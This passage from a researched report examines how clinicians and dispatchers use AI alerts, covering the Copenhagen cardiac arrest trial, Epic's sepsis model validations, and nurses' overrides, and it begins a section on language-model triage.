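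It is also uncertain how much the bill would have helped Kaiser's advice nurses. The Labor Commissioner would have had to decide whether a lower monthly score counted as retaliation, and a manager could have attributed the score to the length of the call.

Newsom signed two related bills. AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision-support software informs care. The nurses' union sponsored the bill, and associations representing physicians opposed it, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, arguing that the bill's definitions were too broad, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*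 (2026).

SB 947 will probably change little about the meetings Vue described, because human managers were already involved. AB 1979 could matter more, because a facility that lets nurses override its software but lowers their scores for doing so has arguably not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgement. It is not yet clear whether regulators or courts will read the law that way.

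## Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert: dispatchers who did not follow a more sensitive model

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen were free to ignore an AI tool that warned them of possible cardiac arrests, whereas some of Kaiser's nurses felt unable to depart from their software. The tool detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, but seeing its alerts made little or no difference to how many arrests they recognised, or how quickly.

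In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood and the patient loses consciousness, so someone else has to call. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions (CPR) until the ambulance arrives. According to Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%. Copenhagen's dispatchers had been missing roughly a quarter of arrests, which was about average. Viereck, Møller and colleagues (2017), in *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls*, found a median recognition rate of 73.9% in 16 studies, although the studies defined recognition in very different ways.

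Cardiac arrests make up about 1% of the city's emergency calls. About 65 dispatchers share the work, so each encounters 10 to 20 arrests a year.

### From the call to the alert

A start-up company built the system for Copenhagen's emergency medical service and trained it on recordings of calls from 2014. During a live call, a speech-recognition model turned the conversation into text. Every second, a second model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. The estimate rose if the caller said that the patient was unconscious, and rose again if the caller then mentioned blue lips. Once the estimate passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen.

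The system ignored background noise, even informative sounds such as the gasps that patients in cardiac arrest sometimes make. In an earlier version, passing buses and scraping chairs sounded enough like gasping to cause many false alarms. The designers still accepted a fair number of false alarms because they considered a missed arrest much more harmful.

The alert gave no reason or probability. It also never indicated that a patient was not in arrest, so it could prompt dispatchers to upgrade a call but not to downgrade one.

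Two papers differ slightly on what dispatchers were supposed to do after an alert. According to *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), a dispatcher who heeded the alert was to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. According to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), the dispatcher first had to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. In both accounts, the dispatcher could then disregard the alert.

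### The randomised trial

Blomberg and colleagues tested the alert from September 2018 to December 2019. Of the dispatchers, 70% were nurses and 30% were paramedics. The model flagged 5,242 eligible calls as suspected arrests, and a computer randomized whether each alert was shown to the dispatcher or only recorded. The researchers then used the national cardiac arrest register to identify which patients had had an arrest. They removed 4,283 false alarms and 305 other calls, such as those in which somebody had started CPR before ringing. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

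| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = .15). Based on the counts in the table, its 95% confidence interval is about −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points. The alert may therefore have helped dispatchers recognize anywhere from none to 70% of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

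The trial was too small to show whether the alert helped dispatchers recognise more arrests. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests without the alert, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. Confirming a true gain of 2.6 points would take about 1,700 arrests in each group, or about seven years at the trial's pace. The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and applied this to calls without one.

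The result for speed is more convincing. Dispatchers recognised an arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. If they had acted on each alert at once, they would have recognised the arrest about 20 seconds sooner, worth about 3% of the patient's chance of survival.

One reason for the small effect is that the alert mostly appeared in calls where dispatchers could recognise the arrest without it. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests across all the calls that the model processed, compared with 90.5% in the trial's control group. The trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and these were probably the ones that callers described most clearly. Zicari and colleagues report that dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same patients, though the model missed fewer.

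Dispatchers failed to recognise only 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert. It is therefore a little misleading to say that they ignored the alerts, although Amann and colleagues write that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on them. The trial shows more clearly that alerts seldom changed what dispatchers did.

The false alarms could provide a better test of whether the alerts influenced dispatchers. Dispatchers saw 2,122 of them, while another 2,161 were hidden from them. If the alerts had any influence, dispatchers should have sent more full emergency responses to the calls where they saw the false alarm. Blomberg and colleagues report the responses only for both groups combined, but they could compare the groups without collecting new data.

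### The cost of following every alert

The model processed 169,049 calls during the trial, including 1,110 arrests. The approximate counts below follow from the percentages that Blomberg and colleagues report.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |
| Arrests recognised | 860 | 943 |
| Arrests missed | 250 | 167 |
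| False alarms | about 700 | about 4,400 |

The model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did but raised about six times as many false alarms. That is about 44 extra false alarms for each extra arrest recognised, close to the 41 estimated earlier for applying the English protocol's rule mechanically.

Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers who followed every alert would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent ambulances with lights and sirens 1,519 more times, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

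The figure of 54 looks too low, because 7.5 percentage points of 1,110 arrests is about 83. The paper does not explain the difference. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests when they saw the alert and 32 when they did not, which adds up to 54, so this number seems to cover only the 654 arrests in the main analysis, while the 83 covers all 1,110. The extra responses, however, come from false alarms in all the randomised calls. Using 83 instead of 54, the ratio falls to about 18 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised. But the wider group includes calls in which somebody was already giving CPR, so recognising the arrest would have helped less.

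In another respect, the calculation may understate the resources needed. Dispatchers had already sent a full emergency response to 2,764 of the 4,283 false alarms. They raised only about 700 false alarms themselves, so they can have suspected a cardiac arrest in at most about 700 of those 2,764 cases. The other 2,000 or more patients presumably got an emergency ambulance for some other reason. Treating them as cardiac arrests might also have meant sending a doctor's vehicle to each.

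Overall, 17.8% of alerts were correct, but most of those concerned arrests that the dispatcher recognised anyway. The alerts that would have changed the dispatcher's decision were the 54 for missed arrests and the 1,519 false alarms, so only about 3.4% of them were correct. The break-even rule for a single call gives a threshold of 4.8% if a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless response, as in the earlier examples. On those terms, dispatchers were right to dismiss these alerts as a group. If missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as a needless response, they should have acted on them.

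Most patients die even if the dispatcher recognises the arrest, so the number of recognised arrests overstates the benefit. If recognition raised a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, recognising the 54 arrests would mean two or three more survivors, with about 560 extra responses for each additional survivor.

This weakens an argument made in both assessments of the system. Zicari and colleagues suggest that letting dispatchers ignore alerts can be expected to lead to more deaths, because the model is more sensitive than they are. Amann and colleagues add that patients might arguably do better with no dispatcher in the decision. Sensitivity alone can't settle this, because a rule that treated every call as a cardiac arrest would have a sensitivity of 100%.

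Dispatchers could also respond to an alert by asking again about consciousness and breathing, which takes fewer resources than sending an ambulance. If that takes 15 seconds, doing it for all 5,242 alerts would have added about 22 hours of call time over 16 months. A 3.4% chance of a cardiac arrest clearly justifies that time. An alert with too many false alarms to justify an automatic response can still be a good reason to repeat two questions. The published results do not show how often dispatchers repeated them.

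### Why the alerts changed so little

The researchers measured how often the alerts were wrong and documented how they introduced the system, but they did not measure what dispatchers thought of it. Zicari and colleagues offer distrust and alert fatigue (becoming less responsive after many false alarms) as untested hypotheses. Their assessment and the one by Amann and colleagues draw on workshops with the system's initiators and outside experts, not on interviews with dispatchers.

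False alarms are the most plausible explanation, because more than four in five alerts were wrong. Dispatchers may have learned, correctly, that any particular alert was probably false. The volume of alerts is unlikely to have worn them down. If 65 dispatchers shared the 2,581 alerts equally, each saw about 40 in 16 months, or one every 12 days.

Dispatchers had few chances to learn that the model was sometimes useful. In the control group, they missed 9.5% of the arrests that the model had detected. At that rate, the alerts shown to dispatchers could have caught about 30 arrests that they would otherwise have missed, or one for every two dispatchers over the whole trial. Ambulance crews also had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they had found, so a dispatcher who dismissed a correct alert might never have learned that it was correct.

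To train dispatchers, the lead researcher presented the system at four one-hour staff meetings, then spent a month at the centre while they tried it out. Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have provided more education. More training might have helped, but only if it gave dispatchers a better reason to act on an alert than the model's greater sensitivity. They needed to know how likely an alert was to be right when they disagreed with it, and what to do in that case.

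Amann and colleagues focus on the fact that dispatchers who disagreed with an alert could not see what had triggered it. They suggest highlighting the words that influenced the model most, which might draw attention to something the dispatcher had dismissed earlier in the call. A dispatcher who saw "blue lips" highlighted could ask about breathing again, or could move on if the alert rested on a misheard word.

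This is a sensible idea, but nobody has shown that it would work here. Methods for explaining such a model only approximate how it reached its result, so the highlighted words may not be the ones that led to it. Amann and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a model's predictions, and made wrong predictions harder to notice. Reading an explanation also takes time, and an alert could save at most about 20 seconds.

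### A tested model in a familiar setting

Before the trial, the researchers had tested the same model on 108,607 calls to the same emergency centre, and they did not retrain it between the two studies. These problems therefore did not come from using the model for an untested purpose. Many models do worse on live data than on old recordings, but this one did about as well on both. Its sensitivity was 84.1% in the earlier test and 85.0% during the trial, and its specificity was 97.3% and 97.4%.

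For detecting arrests, the trial was within the model's validated scope because the patients, language and task were the same. But nobody had tested whether showing the model's result to dispatchers would improve their decisions. The earlier study compared the model with dispatchers, whereas the trial compared dispatchers who saw the alert with dispatchers who did not. A model can outperform dispatchers without its alerts improving their decisions.

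Zicari and colleagues report that the Copenhagen model missed more arrests when the caller did not speak Danish, had a heavy dialect or was not with the patient. In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) examined the model's errors during the trial period. Missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers, according to the summary of the findings by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*.

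A dispatcher should therefore never have taken the absence of an alert as reassurance, especially when talking to a frightened caller in a second language. Another, simpler reason is that a quarter of all calls during the trial went through without any analysis because the servers were too small for the workload. Dispatchers could not tell when this was happening.

The emergency service put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended but before its results appeared in January 2021. The trial's main result makes this decision hard to justify. To defend it, one would have to argue that the alerts might still have a small benefit and did little harm, but the trial's main analysis left out the false alarms, where most of any harm would have occurred.

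### What others have tried since

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Of the 18 they found, only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish trial that tested a different kind of recommendation.

In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had assessed the patients, and could disregard the software.

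The trial ran from 2021 to 2024 and included 1,245 of these situations. Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who later had the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst. Dispatchers who saw the software's choice were correct in 68.3% of cases, compared with 62.5% for those who did not. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7%.

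These dispatchers mostly followed the software, sending the ambulance to the patient it had marked in 80.9% of cases. Dispatchers who could not see the mark chose the same patient in 54.0%. Some dispatchers may also have repeated comparisons in the hope of seeing the software's choice. Spangler and colleagues discarded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher compared the same patients again before any ambulance had left, and the software had hidden its choice in 200 of them.

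The difference from Copenhagen makes sense because the Swedish dispatchers had asked for a comparison and had to choose a patient anyway, so following the software did not require an extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, the alert came unrequested during a call and was usually wrong.

The Swedish trial also provides some evidence that dispatchers' overrides made decisions worse on average. Spangler and colleagues estimate that dispatchers would have been correct in 72.2% of cases if they had always followed the software, 3.9 percentage points more than they achieved. Because they departed from it in only 19.1% of cases, the software must have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than the dispatchers in those cases.

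Showing dispatchers the model's confidence level did not help them decide when to override its choice. The software marked high-confidence choices in red and low-confidence ones in orange. The model's choice was correct in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%). Showing Copenhagen's dispatchers a confidence level might therefore have achieved little without training in how to use it.

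The Swedish evidence is not strong. The researchers stopped the trial early so that one of them could include it in a doctoral thesis. The main result is so close to the threshold for statistical significance that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can determine whether it is significant. Lee and colleagues rate the Swedish trial's risk of bias as high and have some concerns about the Copenhagen trial.

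No later trial has repeated the Copenhagen experiment with better training, fewer false alarms or an alert that gives reasons. Byrsell (2024), in *Race against time*, reports that a similar model tested on 851 recorded Swedish calls recognised 86% of arrests, compared with 84% for dispatchers, and was 28 seconds faster when both recognised the arrest. Like the results that preceded the Copenhagen trial, these are for the model alone.

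Byrsell also studied a new decision-support system that Swedish dispatchers received with training. Among arrests that could be recognised from the call, dispatchers recognised 92% with the new system and 85% with the old one. They gave CPR instructions leading to chest compressions in 75% of calls, up from 61%, and 40 seconds sooner. However, they took 22 seconds longer to send an ambulance. The study did not randomise dispatchers, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Still, it suggests that helping dispatchers through the whole call may achieve more than an alert about one diagnosis.

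Seattle's fire department has used live prompts from Corti, the company behind the Copenhagen system, since December 2023. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that, unlike Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts, these prompts identify callers whom dispatchers could transfer to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Dispatchers may ignore the prompts without penalty. The department says transfers rose by 32%, so dispatchers seem to have acted on at least some of the prompts. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line at more similar rates, but they did not.

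The Copenhagen results provide little support for this use, even though the technology comes from the same company. A wrong prompt in Seattle can delay an ambulance for somebody who needs it, whereas a false alarm in Copenhagen could send one unnecessarily. The Seattle department told Beekman that it had no figures to share on whether the prompts had improved outcomes for callers.

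## Hospital sepsis alerts used beyond what they were tested for

A Copenhagen dispatcher could dismiss an alert and carry on with the call. In some hospitals, a sepsis alert sets off a treatment protocol, so a nurse who doubts the alert has to refuse an instruction. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes one such refusal.

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. During the crew's report, the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. He warned that the usual large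 volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

An earlier report, Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), states that the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor intervened, and does not mention dopamine. She may have had both. The hospital would not discuss the case, and neither report states whether she had sepsis or what happened to her later. But in both reports, the doctor decided against the standard treatment.

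### The prediction and the order

The charge nurse's instruction resulted from a model's prediction that the woman had sepsis and a separate hospital rule that prescribed fluids for patients the model flagged. Such rules follow general guidelines for treating sepsis. According to AACN's *Clinical Voices June 2026* (2026), the 2026 international guidelines include an initial 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. For a woman weighing 60 kilograms, that is 1.8 litres.

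The prediction may have been right, since people with kidney failure also get sepsis and low blood pressure is one of its signs. But a test of how well a model identifies sepsis doesn't show whether a particular treatment suits everyone the model flags.

The break-even rule for a single call can take account of a treatment that does harm. If p is now the chance of sepsis, G the good that rapid fluids do if the patient has it, and H the harm they do whether or not she has it, giving the fluids is worthwhile when

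p > H / G.

Suppose G is 20 and H is 1 for most patients. Fluids are then worthwhile if the chance of sepsis is above 5%. If kidney failure raises H to 10, the chance has to be above 50%. If it raises H above 20, rapid fluids are wrong even for a patient who certainly has sepsis. In recent tests of a widely used model, only 11% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. With these invented values, an alert could justify fluids for most patients but not, by itself, for someone on dialysis.

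Hart therefore didn't have to dispute the prediction. Like Meehl's broken leg, the catheter was easy to verify and close to decisive. But refusing the fluids wasn't enough, because a patient with dangerously low blood pressure still needs some treatment quickly. The hospital could have dealt with both problems without changing the model, by adding a check for kidney failure to the protocol and sending patients who had it straight to a doctor.

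### Epic's sepsis model in independent tests

The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the developer of the Nevada alert as unknown. Much of the independent research on such alerts concerns a model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. This version calculated a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record and updated it several times an hour.

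Researchers usually report the accuracy of such a model as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. The model produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it did identify had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

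Epic's definition of sepsis explains some of the gap. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is of little help with the cases they miss.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they included only scores from before clinicians had ordered any relevant test or treatment. The model had less data that early, which may explain part of the fall.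 Still, an alert that depends on a doctor's orders gives that doctor little new information. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with signs of failing organs. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

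Those figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the second version at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran it at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did the same at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts, but without retraining the model locally.

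| Where and when | Version | Hospital visits | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Michigan, 2018–2020, before clinicians acted | 1 | 77,582 | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2, retrained locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed for the comparison) | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, retrained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
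| Tufts, 2024 | 2, not retrained | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows differ in their patients, alert thresholds and definitions of sepsis, so small differences between their results mean little. But Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same patients, and the second did better at every site, where the first version's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84. In a 2025 emergency department study by Currey and Tarabichi, cited by Dutta and colleagues, the second version also had the higher AUC, at 0.90 compared with 0.77. The second version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis), its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

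These results make the alerts look more accurate than they would seem to a nurse on the ward, because most of them use the highest score from each patient's stay, whereas a nurse has to respond to alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts blocked later ones closer to the onset of sepsis. Locally retrained models did better in the four-system study, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within 12 hours.

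### Five ways to leave the validated scope

A model that did well in tests can still produce bad advice if the patients, inputs, outcome, action taken or times differ from those in the tests.

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Dutta and colleagues found that the second version's AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments but 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is seriously ill. All these tests of the second version were on adults, so they don't show how well it works for children such as William Mead.

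A nurse can notice that a patient belongs to an untested group if the hospital has told her which groups the tests covered, but she can't tell that the alert threshold is wrong for her hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. If the first had used 37, it would have missed many more cases, and the only difference each nurse would have seen is fewer alerts.

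**Different or missing inputs.** The second version's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of the patients with sepsis at the four health systems. If these patients count as missed, the model flagged 42% to 54% of all sepsis cases, not 60%.

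Staff can check whether the blood count is back, and until it is, they should not be reassured by the absence of an alert. Other gaps in the data are harder to see. Software often treats a test nobody ordered as if the result were normal, according to *Potential source of bias in AI models*. A patient whom nobody suspects of sepsis may therefore get a low score because she has had few tests, and the low score may then discourage staff from ordering more. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* calls this a "diagnostic deadlock".

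Nurses can notice such gaps only if they know what information the model uses. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a sepsis system at Duke University's hospital that gave no reasons for its alerts. One nurse there wrongly believed that it searched the record for keywords. She might have trusted or dismissed an alert because of notes the system had never used.

A sepsis model can be accurate for one definition of sepsis and less useful for another. Among 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, 5,832 met the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 2,366 met the one that American hospitals use for quality reporting. A model's warnings may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven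 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. A warning two hours before that point could therefore come five hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

Staff can't tell from the alert which definition the developers used, but they may notice that alerts tend to arrive after they have started treatment. If they report this, the hospital should take it seriously, because Kamran and colleagues found a similar problem in the data.

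The tests of Epic's model measured how well it predicted sepsis. A hospital that uses an alert to order fluids, antibiotics or a blood test also assumes that the treatment or test is right for the patient. Bedside staff are best placed to notice when it isn't, because they can see the patient and know what they are about to do. Hart raised this kind of objection. Staff can ask whether the action would be right for this patient even if the prediction were correct.

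**Change over time.** In April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). A slow change is harder for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Applied to 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, it would miss about one more of the 11 with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. Nurses would be unlikely to notice that change over nine years. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the second version of Epic's model, but they followed it for less than six months.

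### A nurse who followed an alert she doubted

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, followed a sepsis alert for one of her patients even though she was sure it was wrong. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises her account, which first appeared in The Wall Street Journal in 2023. She thought the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor agreed otherwise, and that she could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew his blood, which put him at risk of infection and could add to his costs, and the test was negative for sepsis.

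UC Davis said that its protocols were recommended, not required, and that a nurse who disagreed should use her judgement and contact the doctor. It said it did not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violated standards of care. The two accounts agree that a doctor should be involved but differ on whether a nurse risks punishment. Fear of punishment, like adherence scores at Kaiser, can affect nurses' decisions whatever the written policy is.

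Beebe was right that this patient did not have sepsis but, as with an upgraded call, a negative result does not make the blood test a mistake. Leukaemia was also an ambiguous reason to dismiss the alert, because it can disturb the blood results that a model uses, making a false alarm more likely, but it also makes patients more vulnerable to infection. If a missed case of sepsis is 50 times as bad as a needless blood test, testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of sepsis is above 2%. The catheter in Nevada was a much better reason to depart from the protocol, because it made the treatment dangerous.

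Beebe also complained in National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) that the hospital's Epic alerts often flagged the wrong patients and had failed to go off for patients she sent to intensive care. Her experience fits the research on the first version, though it is unclear from the magazine which version the hospital used.

Her union's survey of 1,042 nurses suggests that others have faced similar conflicts. About a quarter said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission to, and 31% said they could not. The survey does not show how often the nurses were right.

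### The case for keeping the alerts

Staff often miss sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Even Epic's first version flagged 183 Michigan patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Assuming that 14% of such patients die, that the alerts would have brought their treatment forward by three hours, and that each hour saved cuts deaths by about 4%, the alerts would have prevented about three deaths in ten months. Checking each of the 6,971 flagged patients once, for five minutes, would have taken nurses about 580 hours, or a little under 200 hours for each death prevented, which many hospitals would accept. A poor alert can still justify a quick check, though not automatically giving the patient a litre or two of fluid.

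Some studies report fewer deaths where hospitals use alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). That would be a large benefit if the alerts caused it.

However, alerts can lower the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients and 14 die. After it introduces alerts, it also diagnoses 24 milder cases, all of whom would have survived anyway. The death rate falls from 14% to 11.3%, which is also a reduction of 19%. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about the one study they found linking Epic's model to fewer deaths. That study reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began, but it compared patients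 from before and after that point and used billing codes to identify them.

Another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, has had promising results. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 hospital visits, in which the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. This result supports responding quickly, but the study did not compare hospitals with and without the system. Clinicians may also have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was more obvious or easier to treat.

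The best evidence comes from a randomised study of CONCERN, a model that predicts when hospital patients are getting worse, whatever the cause. It uses patterns in nurses' records, such as extra checks on a patient who worries them. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death among nearly 60,000 patients. A high score prompts staff to work out what is wrong but does not prescribe a treatment, so the result is poor support for a sepsis alert that triggers fluids. The study left out cancer and transplant units, so it would not have covered Beebe's patient.

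### What a hospital could test

A hospital can start by running the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did. It should count only alerts that arrive before staff have acted, and report results separately for each ward and for groups such as dialysis and leukaemia patients. This would show whether the model works on the hospital's own patients and which threshold to use.

To test separately whether the protocol's treatment is safe, doctors could review 300 flagged patients without seeing the protocol's orders and write down what they would do. The hospital would then look for patients for whom the standard order would be dangerous. If there were one such patient in every 100, the review would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The hospital could then discover the problem before the alerts went live, without anyone receiving the wrong treatment.

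Finding out whether alerts save lives requires a randomised trial. As in Copenhagen, a computer could randomly decide whether staff see each flagged patient's alerts. Researchers would then compare deaths among all flagged patients, so extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could not distort the result. Suppose 20% of flagged patients have sepsis and, without alerts, 14% of those with sepsis and 3% of the others die. If alerts cut sepsis deaths by 19%, the trial would need about 26,000 flagged patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, so several hospitals would have to take part.

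The hospital should repeat the silent checks every year and after any major change in its patients, tests or software. It should also record each time a nurse objects to an order and why. One well-founded objection about a dialysis patient would justify correcting the fluid rule for everyone.

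## Language models that recommend a level of care

A sepsis model predicts one condition from data in a patient's record, so a hospital can check its predictions against what happened. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text and will give advice on any complaint a patient can describe. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and said within weeks that about 40 million people a day were asking it about health.

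### No list of questions to check

Anyone who reads the chest pain protocol can see that it doesn't ask about cancer, and NHS England could tell a coroner that NHS Pathways had no question about blue lips. A language model has no list of questions to read, so someone has to test whether it takes cancer into account when a caller has fleeting chest pain, preferably with several wordings, because the advice may change with the phrasing.

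This flexibility could help atypical patients. If the man in the invented call mentions that he is having chemotherapy, a model can use that fact even though nobody wrote a question about it. But the model may overlook it and reply just as fluently. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers had the chatbots rate their confidence in each recommendation. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. NHS 111 call handlers must get help after recording three "not sure" answers, but a similar rule based on the chatbots' own ratings would have caught none of those 23 emergencies.

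### ChatGPT Health and two diagnoses

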